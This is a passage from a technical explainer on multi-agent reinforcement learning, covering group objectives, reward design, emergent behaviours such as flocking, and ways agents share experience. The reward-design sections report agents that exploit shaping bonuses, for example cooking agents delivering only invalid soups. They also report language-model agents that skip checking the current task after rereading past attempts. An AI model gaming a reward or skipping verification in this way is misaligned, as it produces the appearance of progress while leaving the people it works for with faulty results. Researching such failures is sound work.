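# Emergent collective behaviour and group objectives in learning agents that share experience and policies

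## How groups of learning agents work

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment at the same time. Each program, called an agent, observes, acts and receives a numerical reward. These agents move robots through warehouses, steer simulated cars, trade in electronic markets and play team games. The field grew out of reinforcement learning and game theory in the early 1990s and expanded quickly from the mid-2010s, once researchers began to build agents from neural networks. Teams of language-model agents, which read and write text and operate software, now raise many of the same problems.

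People who build a group of learning agents usually want it to achieve something as a whole, such as clearing a warehouse or keeping traffic flowing. The group objective, written *G*, measures how well the group does this. Each agent learns only from its own reward, which may differ from *G*, and the agents around it are changing too. As a result, agents develop habits that nobody programmed, such as settling on conventions, dividing the labour, leaving the work to their teammates or colluding.

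### One agent learning from reward

A single agent works in a loop. At each time step it receives an observation of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule that maps observations to actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, so it has to try actions and see what reward follows. It must balance exploring with repeating what has worked.

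An action that pays now may cost more later, so the agent's target is the return, the sum of rewards over time:

$$u = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return an agent can expect from state *s* onward if it follows policy π. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the average return it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows π afterwards. The standard textbook, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), gives the example of a rover on Mars that has to get back to base. On a steep slope that leads straight there, the rover has an equal chance of arriving, for a reward of 10, or falling, for −10, so the average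 return is zero. On a longer route, it loses a point at each of two sites and has about a 0.3 chance of getting stuck, for −3, but the average return before discounting is above 4.

Some algorithms learn the action values and then pick the action with the highest one. Others adjust the policy directly. If φ stands for the policy's weights and $J(\phi)$ for the expected return, the basic policy gradient is

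$$\nabla_\phi J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi(a \mid o;\phi)\right]$$

Here *o* is what the agent has observed and *u* is the return that followed action *a*. The gradient term gives the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely, and the return determines how far to move them, so actions followed by high returns become more common. The formula does not account for why a return was high, which does little harm when there is one agent but considerable harm when there are ten.

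### The Markov game

The usual model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In the notation of *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), the game has *N* agents, a set of states and a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent *i*. At each step all agents act at once, and their choices form a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$. A transition function $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the probability of each next state, and each agent receives its own reward $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$. In most realistic versions an agent sees only part of the state, such as the few squares around it, and has to act on what it remembers.

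The reward functions $R_i$ define the group's incentives. If they are all identical, the game has a common reward and the agents form a team. If they always sum to zero, one side's gain is the other's loss. Otherwise the agents have mixed motives, with some interests shared and some opposed. Changing only the rewards can turn a team game into a mixed-motive one, as in a foraging game that Albrecht and colleagues use throughout their book. Agents move around a grid and collect items, some of which take two agents to lift. The agents are a team if each of them gets 1 point whenever any agent collects an item, but they have mixed motives if only those that did the lifting get points, and two agents may then race for the same item.

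Common and individual rewards both have advantages and drawbacks. A common reward removes the incentive to gain at a teammate's expense, and Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that a single score for the whole group is often easy to define when individual scores are not. But a common reward also rewards each agent for what others did, which makes it hard to work out how much each one contributed. This is called the credit assignment problem. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, according to Du and colleagues, but games that use them contain many poor equilibria. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own behaviour, and a group can remain in one that is bad for everybody.

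### Why learning together is harder

The simplest way to train a group is to give each agent an ordinary single-agent algorithm and let it treat the others as part of the scenery. From agent *i*'s side, the probability of reaching the next state is then

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ means the actions of everyone else. The other agents' policies $\pi_j$ are inside the formula. Whenever they learn, the world that agent *i* faces changes, although the physics of the game stays put. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It removes the conditions under which the standard proofs of convergence hold, and it makes old data misleading. Albrecht and colleagues describe a chess learner with a weak opening that wins only because its opponent has not yet found the reply. After the opponent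 finds it, the learner's memory is still full of wins, and it goes on training on them.

Non-stationarity can also lead a group to a worse outcome than it could have reached. In the game Stag Hunt, two hunters each get 4 if both go for the stag and 2 if both go for hares. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Early in training the partner's choices are close to random, so hunting the stag yields 2 on average and hunting hares yields 2.5. Both agents shift towards hares, which lowers the average return from the stag further, and they end up with 2 each. Neither can then gain by switching alone. However, having more learning agents can sometimes help. Du and colleagues cite work by Leibo and others in which a growing population led agents to explore strategies they would otherwise have had little reason to try.

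The obvious cure is to treat the group as one big agent that chooses the whole joint action. The trouble is arithmetic. Ten agents with 5 actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions in every single state, and ten more agents bring the number to about 95 trillion. Ten separate learners have 5 options apiece. (The growth comes from adding agents that bring new actions with them. Splitting the controls of one power plant among more agents leaves the number of joint settings as it was.)

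Albrecht and colleagues compared central and independent learning on an 11 by 11 foraging grid with two agents and two items. In each state, the central learner had 36 joint actions to explore, while the independent learners had 6 each. The independent learners improved faster, and both methods eventually found the best plan, which takes 13 steps. Independent learning is therefore a serious baseline despite its theoretical problems. This was an easy test, though, because there were only two agents and both could see the whole of a small grid.

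### Training centrally, acting separately

In most current work, agents train together using all the information available, but each learns a policy that needs only its own observations. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to the team decision theory of the 1950s and says that nobody has formally defined it. In Amato's broad reading, training may use anything that will be unavailable when the agents act, including the true state of the environment, the other agents' policies or a joint estimate of value.

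A common version adds a second network, the critic, to the policies. During training, the critic receives all the agents' observations and estimates the team's expected return. Each policy receives only its own agent's observations, and the training algorithm uses the critic's estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. When training ends, the designers discard the critic, and the agents can act without a link to a central computer. This suits cars or drones that cannot pool their camera feeds in real time. However, all the agents' observations must be available during training, which usually takes place in a simulator. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, describes the scheme as dominant in current research but warns that central training may be infeasible where privacy matters or the system is fully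 distributed.

### Experience, parameters and records

"Sharing" has at least three meanings in this field, and they have different effects.

Agents can share experience during training. Each agent keeps its own network but trains on the others' observations, actions and rewards, for instance by sampling from a shared pool of stored steps. This changes each agent's weights, but the agents can still end up with different policies.

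Learning agents can share parameters, so that several agents run and train the same network. Any agent's experience then changes the weights for all of them. Two agents with the same observations will follow the same policy unless the designers add something to the input that tells them apart.

Finally, agents can share a record while they work, such as a message board, a code repository or a common memory. Reading the record changes an agent's input and therefore its behaviour, but its weights change only if somebody later uses the record as training data.

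This matters a great deal for language-model agents, many of which adapt through what they read while they work instead of updating their weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual retraining. It describes an agent that retrieves a written skill from an external memory, carries it out with a frozen model, and then revises the skill based on the result.

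Such adaptation can improve performance substantially. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 9 billion parameters on 109 tasks in four settings, including repairing a software library and fixing database queries. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without any memory, and 49.4% when it could read its past attempts with its weights frozen. Adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised this only slightly, to 51.6%. The agents that reread their attempts looked fewer things up, but they also often skipped inspecting and checking the current task. The weight updates helped to restore those checks. Each agent in these experiments read its own history, but when agents read one another's, both good and bad shortcuts can spread between them.

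### Emergent behaviour: learning to flock

A group behaviour is emergent if it is a regularity that is not specified in any agent's instructions or reward. Emergent behaviour can be good or bad. Complex systems researchers have long studied how simple, identical units produce large-scale structure by interacting. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) point out in *Collective cooperative intelligence* that with learning agents, the modeller no longer has to fix the units' rules in advance, because the agents learn them.

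*Learning to flock through reinforcement* (Durve, Peruani and Celani, 2019) gives a clear, harmless example. Its agents are points that move at constant speed in a flat box whose opposite edges join up. Each agent perceives the others within a radius of 1, but observes only the angle between its own heading and the average heading of those neighbours. At each step, it turns by one of a few fixed angles or keeps straight on. It receives a penalty of 1 if it then has fewer neighbours than before and no penalty otherwise, so the reward does not directly depend on direction.

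Every agent has its own table, with one entry for each pair of observed angle *s* and turn *a*, and all entries start at zero. After each step it updates the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,c - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where *c* is the cost just paid and α = 0.005. The entry drifts towards the average immediate cost of that turn at that angle. The agent mostly takes the turn with the lowest entry and now and then a random one. It ignores the future beyond the next step, and it shares nothing.

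Durve and colleagues first put one learner among 200 "teachers" programmed to align with their neighbours. Training reduced how often the learner lost a neighbour from about every other step to about one step in ten. Its final policy was the same as the teachers', although it got no reward for imitating them. They then removed the teachers and had all the agents learn from scratch. Within a few hundred episodes the group was flocking. At the finest setting, with 128 angles and 28 turns, agents kept all their neighbours about 97% of the time, and each had separately learned to turn towards the average heading. This rule works because two agents moving at the same speed in the same direction stay the same distance apart.

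Those agents could observe only the angle to their neighbours' heading, so there was little else they could learn. In *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (Brambati, Celani and colleagues, 2025), agents in unbounded space could also head for the middle of their neighbours, and each chose how far to do that and how far to align. When agents were penalised only for distance from their neighbours, they learned to head for the middle and formed a compact, disordered swarm. When they were also penalised for crowding, they flocked, with headings almost perfectly aligned. Neither version rewarded alignment directly, and adding the crowding penalty to each agent's reward changed the pattern the whole group formed.

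Brambati and colleagues also compared agents that trained one shared table with agents that each trained their own. With 100 agents, both groups flocked, but the shared table settled sooner, after about 30 episodes. With 1,600 agents, the separate learners partly lost cohesion because some of them had not met enough situations to learn a good policy in the time available.

Agents can also learn to flock when they are rewarded only for escaping a predator, as in *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). One agent trained at a time, and after each episode all the others received a copy of its policy. The agents flocked even though they would have earned more reward by simply turning away from the predator. The paper suggests that staying in the swarm is an equilibrium, comparable to mutual betrayal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but leaves testing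 this explanation to later work.

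## Writing down the group objective and checking the rewards against it

Turning what the designers have in mind into rewards for the agents takes several translations, so it helps to keep four things apart:

- what the designers want from the group
- the objective *G*, the formula they write to measure it
- the reward each agent receives
- what the agents learn to pursue

Each step down this list can lose something, and the repair depends on which step went wrong.

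### Where the losses occur

*G* omits whatever its designers did not think of or could not measure. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, studied games in which a team pursues an evader. The pursuers needed a shared reward to learn sophisticated teamwork, but teams with ordinary policies learned strategies that steered the captures towards one member. This is a problem only if the designers also wanted the agents to fare equally. In that case *G* was incomplete, and better training would not have helped. Grupen evened out the captures by restricting the policies so that two pursuers that swap places also swap actions.

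A complete *G* can still be hard to turn into rewards. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, trained two chefs in the cooking game Overcooked. A counter separates the chefs, so one has to pass ingredients to the other, and only a soup with three onions earns the 20 points for delivery. The chefs almost never deliver such a soup early in training, so the game adds bonuses for intermediate steps, including 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, whether or not it matches the order. Chefs trained on these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All 407 were invalid, and 386 contained a single onion.

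Who gets a bonus also matters. The built-in version gives the bonus to the chef that performs the action, so the chef that hands over the onions gets nothing. The average return was 0.4 with this version and rose to 65.6 when Urgun and Gungor split the same bonuses equally between the two chefs.

The last loss occurs during learning. Urgun and Gungor also tried rewarding the chefs with only the delivery points, divided equally, which matches *G* exactly. After 409,600 training steps the chefs still scored zero, because they had so rarely received any reward to learn from.

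### Ten robots and two zones

A reward can resemble *G* closely and still lead the group away from it. Suppose that ten robots each choose between two zones. Zone A pays each robot 10 minus the number of robots there, and zone B pays 2.5 each. Every robot's reward is what it collects, and *G* is the total. With *n* robots in A,

$$G(n) = n(10-n) + 2.5\,(10-n)$$

| Robots in A | Each robot in A gets | Each robot in B gets | Total *G* |
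|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2.5 | 38.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 34 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.5 | 28.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 21 |

The best split puts four robots in A, for a total reward of 39. But a robot in B can raise its own reward from 2.5 to 5 by moving to A. Its arrival lowers the reward of each of the four robots already there by 1, so the total falls by 1.5. The next robot to move gets 4 instead of 2.5, and the one after that gets 3.

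The robots stop moving once seven are in A. A robot in A gets 3 and would get 2.5 in B. A robot in B gets 2.5 and would get 2 as the eighth robot in A. No robot can gain by moving alone, so this is an equilibrium, with a total of 28.5. With fewer than seven in A, some robot in B gains by joining them, and with more than seven, some robot in A gains by leaving. Every equilibrium in which the robots make definite choices therefore has exactly seven in A.

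Each robot is doing the best it can, given where the others are. The group loses 10.5 points because a robot's reward includes what it collects but not the losses its presence causes the others.

The ten rewards add up to *G* exactly, but this does not prove that they are sound. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* makes the same point about traffic. If *G* is the sum of how well all the drivers do, any change that helps every driver must raise *G*. Rush hour is still slow because each driver picks a route separately and has no incentive to make changes that would help everybody.

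### The price of anarchy

Game theorists measure this kind of loss with the price of anarchy, which is the best achievable *G* divided by *G* at the worst equilibrium. For the robots, it is 39 / 28.5, or about 1.37. *Cities at Play* (2026) explains that "anarchy" refers to every agent acting individualistically. Some works, including *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018), invert the ratio, which would make it 0.73 for the robots.

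The loss can be tiny or arbitrarily large. In an example from *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (2026), selfish users crowd onto the faster servers and leave one server idle, but the system's cost rises by only about 0.396%. *Cities at Play* constructs a game about urban neighbourhoods in which the ratio grows without limit as one parameter approaches zero.

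The price of anarchy also depends on which equilibria are counted. Suppose each robot picks A at random with probability 0.72. On average, 6.5 of the other nine are in A, so a robot can expect 2.5 from either zone and has no reason to change. This is an equilibrium, but the expected total is only 25, the same as if zone A did not exist, and the price of anarchy rises to 1.56. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) finds a similar gap among searchers opening boxes. One searcher per box can be an equilibrium, and so can wasteful random choice. In that game, the price of anarchy is at most 2 − 1/*N* for *N* searchers. The bound also holds for the average play of learners that never reach an equilibrium, provided that each eventually does about as well as its best fixed choice would have.

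The price of anarchy also depends on where zero is set. If every robot gets 10 extra points wherever it goes, its incentives are unchanged but the ratio drops from 1.37 to 139 / 128.5, or 1.08. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) deals with this in traffic by measuring each traveller's gain relative to an outside option, such as not travelling. Without a meaningful zero, a price of anarchy close to 1 is weak evidence that the rewards are good.

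### Factoredness and learnability

Designers can work out the equilibria of ten robots with pencil and paper, but not those of hundreds of agents with neural-network policies. For larger systems, they need tests they can apply to the rewards themselves. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed two such tests at NASA's Ames Research Center in the late 1990s.

The first is factoredness. Write *z* for the state of the whole group, including what every agent does, $z_i$ for agent *i*'s part of it and $z_{-i}$ for everyone else's. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system factored if, for every agent *i* with reward $g_i$,

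$$g_i(z) \ge g_i(z') \iff G(z) \ge G(z')$$

whenever *z* and *z′* differ only in agent *i*'s part. In other words, an agent that raises its own reward also raises *G*, as long as the others stay put. Its move may still lower another agent's reward. The condition also does not cover several agents changing at once.

Most real rewards pass this test in some situations and fail it in others. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, therefore define a degree of factoredness:

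$$F_{g_i}(z) = \frac{\sum_{z'} u\big[(g_i(z)-g_i(z'))\,(G(z)-G(z'))\big]}{\sum_{z'} 1}$$

Here *u* is 1 if the product in brackets is positive and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of alternatives for which the reward and *G* move in the same direction. When one robot chooses between the zones with zero to nine others in A, its reward and *G* agree in seven of the ten cases. They disagree when four, five or six others are there, because choosing A then gives the robot a higher reward but lowers the total. If all ten cases count equally, the average is 0.7. But if the others choose their zones by coin toss, those three cases occur about 66% of the time and the average falls to 0.34, so a designer who measures factoredness in the wrong situations can overestimate it.

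Learnability measures how clearly an agent's own effect stands out in its reward. Agogino and Tumer compare *z* with an alternative *z′* in two ways:

$$L(g_i, z, z') = \frac{\lvert g_i(z) - g_i(z'_i, z_{-i})\rvert}{\lvert g_i(z) - g_i(z_i, z'_{-i})\rvert}$$

The numerator is the change in the reward when only agent *i* switches to its part of *z′*. The denominator is the change when everyone except agent *i* switches. Averaging over many alternatives gives agent *i*'s learnability, a signal-to-noise ratio.

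A shared reward is perfectly factored because every agent's reward is *G*, but its learnability is usually poor. If the other nine robots choose by coin toss, one robot's choice of A over B lowers the expected total by 2.5, while the others' choices make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 4 to 6. The robot needs many rounds to detect its own effect, and more robots would add more noise. *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Bagnell and Ng, proves that in the worst case, algorithms that rely only on a global reward need a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents.

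At the other extreme, the designers could set each robot's reward to what it would collect alone, which is 9 in A and 2.5 in B. The other robots then have no effect on the reward, so the denominator is zero and the learnability is infinite. All ten robots quickly learn to go to A, where they collect nothing.

The two tests conflict because the value of an action usually depends on what others do. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives a simple example in which *G* is the product of agent *i*'s number and another agent's. Raising agent *i*'s number increases *G* if the other number is positive and decreases it if the other number is negative. A perfectly learnable reward depends only on agent *i*'s own number, so it cannot be right in both cases. Designers can fully satisfy both tests only when *G* splits into separate parts, one for each agent.

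A reward between these extremes can do better. If the designers subtract from *G* a term that depends only on the other agents, the reward stays factored, and a well-chosen term removes much of the noise. Difference rewards work this way, and they would make four robots in A the equilibrium.

Wolpert and colleagues tested the theory on 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night was worth most with six visitors and almost nothing when it was packed. Because there were far too many agents for seven nights, the best plan was to put 132 of them on one night and six on each of the others. When the agents at the bar split each night's value equally, their rewards added up to *G*, but the agents spread out evenly and overcrowded every night. In a typical run, the weekly total was 3.25 after 2,000 weeks, compared with about 13 for the best plan. With *G* as a shared reward,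 the total was 6.01 at that point, and the agents needed about 6,500 weeks to reach the best plan. With a difference reward, they reached it more than 30 times faster.

### Checking rewards in practice

Designers can estimate factoredness and learnability before training. Agogino and Tumer simulated 30 rovers that had to observe points of interest, where only the closest observation of each point counted towards *G*. They recorded the states that rovers reached by acting at random, then calculated both properties for several candidate rewards. A reward based on everything the rover itself observed was perfectly learnable, but in some kinds of state it agreed with *G* less often than chance. In the harder version of the task, where the points moved between episodes, this analysis identified a good reward about a hundred times faster than full simulations.

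Urgun and Gungor ran a related check on their chefs by replaying a recorded moment twice, once with a chef acting and once with it standing still, and comparing the rewards. The built-in reward gave 5 more points for picking up a worthless soup than for doing nothing. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then used these measurements to rewrite the reward.

The model's first repair penalised invalid soups. The chefs stopped delivering them, but they delivered no valid ones either. The return rose to 110.7 only when the model also added a shared bonus for placing useful ingredients, and a further revision raised it to 128.7. In fresh training runs, the final reward produced an average return of 87.2, compared with 37.3 for a reward from an otherwise identical search without the measurements. The simple equal split averaged 65.6, but the final reward's lead over it is less certain because there were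 only five runs of each and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

The result of changing who gets the credit is much clearer. When Urgun and Gungor gave the whole placement bonus to the chef at the pot and left the team's total unchanged, the return fell to 0.4 again and useful placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. This applies only to learners that keep a separate reward for each agent, since the split doesn't affect learners that add the rewards together.

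Many later methods give each agent a learned estimate of value instead of a hand-written reward. Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues (2022) apply the same two tests to these estimates in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that several popular methods achieve high factoredness but do not explicitly address learnability, and that this limits them in complex tasks with many agents.

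### Potential games

In some games, it is possible to predict where selfish choices will lead. A potential game has a single function Φ, the potential, which changes by the same amount as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. If agents take turns making moves that benefit them, Φ rises with every move. In a game with finitely many actions, Φ must eventually stop rising, and the agents are then at an equilibrium.

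The ten robots are playing a potential game, with

$$\Phi(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (10-k) + 2.5\,(10-n)$$

This potential is 45 with four robots in A and peaks at 49.5 with seven. As robots move to A one at a time, the potential rises steadily to that peak while *G* falls from 39 to 28.5. The robots have to take turns, because if all six in B move at once to get the 5 points on offer in A, all ten end up there and earn nothing.

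Designers who can choose the rewards usually make the potential function match the global objective, according to *Communication-Free Distributed Coverage for Networked Systems* (2015). *A Potential Game Approach for Information-Maximizing Cooperative Planning of Sensor Networks* (2014) does this for sensors, so any sensor that improves its own score also increases the information the network gathers.

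Even so, the agents may stop at a local peak. Suppose the two hunters in the Stag Hunt both receive their combined catch as a reward. Hunting hares together yields 4, and if one hunter switches to the stag, the total drops to 3. They stay with hares, although hunting the stag together would yield 8. Giving everyone *G* is therefore not always the best protection against a bad equilibrium. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) compared this approach, on a large set of generated resource-allocation problems, with rewards calculated to make the worst equilibrium as good as possible. The calculated rewards improved the price of anarchy by a factor of about 1.144 on average.

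### When every agent meets its specification and the group fails

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the gap between the group's goal and the agents' individual goals to define unwanted emergence. Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the true specification of what the group should do, and let $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_1, \dots, \hat{\mathcal{F}}_N$ be the local specifications from which the agents learn, including their rewards and what they can observe. Emergence, in this sense, is behaviour that satisfies all the local specifications but violates the true one:

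$$\hat{\mathcal{F}}_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \hat{\mathcal{F}}_N \ \text{holds, but}\ \mathcal{F}^* \ \text{does not}$$

This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of emergence, which also covers harmless patterns such as flocking. It takes the true specification as given, but Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that designers rarely have a perfect one and that trained agents often meet their local specifications only most of the time.

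They demonstrated the problem in two small grid worlds, each with two agents that lost a point for every step and gained 50 for reaching a target. Some agents learned by reinforcement, and others planned their routes with a simple algorithm. Each agent trained or planned alone and met the other only in the test, as machines from different manufacturers might.

In the coin-collecting task, the agents had to gather all the coins in as few steps as possible. A learning agent observed its own position and that of the nearest coin. In the main example, both agents headed for the same coin. One reached it first and collected all five coins in 20 steps, while the other trailed it and collected nothing. Altmann and colleagues then generated 20 layouts with between 2 and 12 coins, and both types of agent showed the unwanted behaviour in 15 of them.

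The result was worse in the two-room task, where each agent had to reach a target in the other's room through a single doorway. The agents started at equal distances from the doorway, took the shortest route, arrived together and blocked each other until the episode ended after 30 steps. Either agent would have reached its target easily on its own.

The repairs changed the costs or observations that guided the agents but kept their goals the same. In the coin task, Altmann and colleagues changed how the learning agents chose targets by making a coin count as further away if the other agent stood on the path to it. They gave the planning agents a step cost that varied across the grid. In the main example, one agent then collected two coins and the other three, and across the generated layouts both repairs saved at least four steps on average. In the two-room task, one learning agent first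 made a short detour to an extra target, and both agents finished within 13 steps. The planning agents, which used a distorted map of costs, needed 16.8 steps on average.

These results show that small changes can remove a known fault, but they are weaker evidence about how to find one. Altmann and colleagues built the starting positions to produce the conflicts and fitted some of the repairs to the particular map. The coin repair can fail if the agents' paths cross only just before the coin. Training in the two-room task was also unreliable, converging for only six of ten random seeds.

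## Deciding which experience the agents share

A reward that matches *G* helps little if the agents hardly ever receive it, which is why the Overcooked chefs scored zero. When one agent finds a reward, its teammates could learn from what it did instead of having to find the reward themselves. Researchers have tried this since the early 1990s, and the results depend heavily on what the agents share and how much.

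### Hunters on a grid

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents*, Tan (1993) compared cooperating learners with the same number of independent ones. The agents were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a small grid. Each hunter saw only the nearest prey within a limited range and learned a table of action values. The cooperating hunters shared current sensations, past episodes or policies.

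When hunters shared sensations, one with no prey in sight could use its partner's sighting. This helped when the hunters could see far, but it made training worse at the shortest range of vision, because the partner lost the prey before the other hunter could learn to catch up with it.

To share an episode, a hunter that caught its prey sent the whole chase to its partner, which replayed it to update its own table. To share policies, the hunters either used one common table or averaged their two tables every 10, 50 or 200 steps. All these methods made learning faster, but none improved final performance. Tan found no conclusive evidence that one was better than another. Episodes from an expert hunter sped up learning the most.

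The methods differed more in how much data the hunters had to send and whether the hunters had to be identical. A hunter sharing its policy has to send the whole table, whereas an episode contains only the steps of one chase. Episodes are also useful to a hunter with a different range of vision, as long as it can interpret them, but Tan's method of sharing policies requires identical hunters.

In these tests a hunter could catch prey alone, so it would eventually have learned to do so without help. Tan also tried prey that only two hunters together could catch. Hunters that could not see each other often chased different prey and never became good at the task. When each hunter could also see its partner, the hunters learned more slowly at first because they had many more situations to learn about, but they ended up far better. When they shared sightings as well, they started even more slowly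 and ended up better still.

### Learning from a teammate's actions

When rewards are rare, an agent may learn nothing by itself, so sharing episodes can affect how well it finally performs as well as how fast it learns. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) presents an algorithm for such tasks. Each agent has its own policy network, with weights $\phi_i$, and value network $V_i$. It trains on its own steps and on those of every other agent.

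Take the agent's own steps first. Where the basic policy gradient uses the return, actor-critic algorithms use a less noisy quantity, which compares what happened with what the agent expected:

$$\delta_i^{(k)} = r_k + \gamma V_i(o'_k) - V_i(o_k)$$

Here agent *i* evaluates a step that agent *k* took, from observation $o_k$ to $o'_k$ with reward $r_k$. For its own steps (*k* = *i*), the agent minimises $-\log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\,\delta_i^{(i)}$, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected.

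An agent cannot treat a teammate's steps in the same way, because the teammate chose its actions with a different policy. Let $g(a)$ be the update that agent *i* would make after action *a*. It needs the average of $g$ over the actions that it would choose itself, but the data contain the actions that agent *k* chose. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_k$ solves the problem:

$$\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid o)\,g(a) = \sum_a \pi_k(a \mid o)\,\frac{\pi_i(a \mid o)}{\pi_k(a \mid o)}\,g(a)$$

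The right-hand side is an average over agent *k*'s actions, with each action multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is the importance weight:

$$w_{ik} = \frac{\pi_i(a_k \mid o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k \mid o_k)}$$

Adding the weighted steps of all the teammates to the agent's own gives the loss for the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi_i) = -\log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\,\delta_i^{(i)} - \lambda \sum_{k \ne i} w_{ik}\,\log \pi_i(a_k \mid o_k)\,\delta_i^{(k)}$$

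The training algorithm treats $w_{ik}$ and $\delta$ as constants when it calculates the gradient. The value network learns from the same steps by minimising the squared $\delta$ terms, weighted in the same way. The constant λ sets how much the teammates' experience counts. At λ = 0, the agents are independent learners. Christianos and colleagues used λ = 1 and found that a wide range of values worked about equally well.

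Suppose at a junction, agent *k* turns left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, while agent *i* would turn left with probability 0.4 and right with probability 0.6. The weight is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for a left turn and 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for a right turn. If a left turn is worth 1 and a right turn 2, agent *i* should expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. The plain average of agent *k*'s data is 1.2. The weights correct this to 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 × 2 = 1.6.

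The correction becomes unreliable when the policies differ greatly. If agent *k* turned right only 1% of the time, a single right turn would have a weight of 60 and could outweigh every other step in the update.

The weight also corrects only for the learner's own choice of action, not for the difference in teammates. Agent *k*'s teammates included agent *i*, but if the two swapped places, agent *i* would have agent *k* as a teammate instead. The derivation therefore assumes that each agent perceives its reward as depending only on its own action, and that the agents are symmetric, meaning that if two of them swap places, the environment treats each exactly as it treated the other. The first assumption is false whenever two agents have to lift an item together, so in such tasks the method is an approximation.

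### What the shared steps achieved

Christianos and colleagues tested the algorithm in four environments with rare rewards, using five random seeds. The first was a chase in which at least two of three predators had to reach the prey together. The second was a simplified battle from the video game StarCraft, in which the agents got a reward only at the end. The third was the foraging game in which some items need several agents, and the fourth was a warehouse in which robots got a point for each requested shelf they delivered. Each robot saw only the squares next to it and had to put one shelf back before it could fetch another.

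They compared the algorithm with independent learning and with a single network that all the agents used. In the hardest warehouse task, its final returns were about 70% higher than those of independent learners and about 160% higher than those of the single network. In the chase, it learned to catch the prey, but neither baseline did. Sharing experience made no significant difference in the easiest foraging task, where agents found rewards without much exploration. In the StarCraft battle, no method learned to win, and the agents that shared experience learned to run away.

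Sharing added at most about 4% to the running time. However, each agent trained on several times as much data as an independent learner, which accounts for some of the gain. The single network also trained on everyone's data and did worse, so the amount of data cannot explain all of the gain.

Christianos and colleagues suggest that sharing experience helped the agents by keeping them improving at similar rates. When robots learn separately in the warehouse, the first to succeed may deliver all the requested shelves, leaving the others few chances to earn a reward. In the chase, one skilled predator earns no reward while its partners still move aimlessly.

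The agents still learned different policies. Most importance weights were between 0.5 and 1.5, so the agents gave somewhat different probabilities to the same actions. Christianos and colleagues attributed this to the networks' different random initial weights and to a training term that encouraged each agent to keep its own choices varied. The agents could therefore divide up work in ways that were harder for copies of one network.

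The same idea had less effect on Q-learning, which estimates action values and trains on samples of past steps stored in a replay buffer. Here Christianos and colleagues kept the number of training samples equal with and without sharing. Sharing raised average returns in a foraging task, but in a warehouse task it mainly reduced the variation between runs.

### Sharing only the surprises

Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2023), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, got much better results from Q-learning by having agents share very little. Each agent calculates how far a step departed from its expectations:

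$$\text{surprise} = \left|\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right|$$

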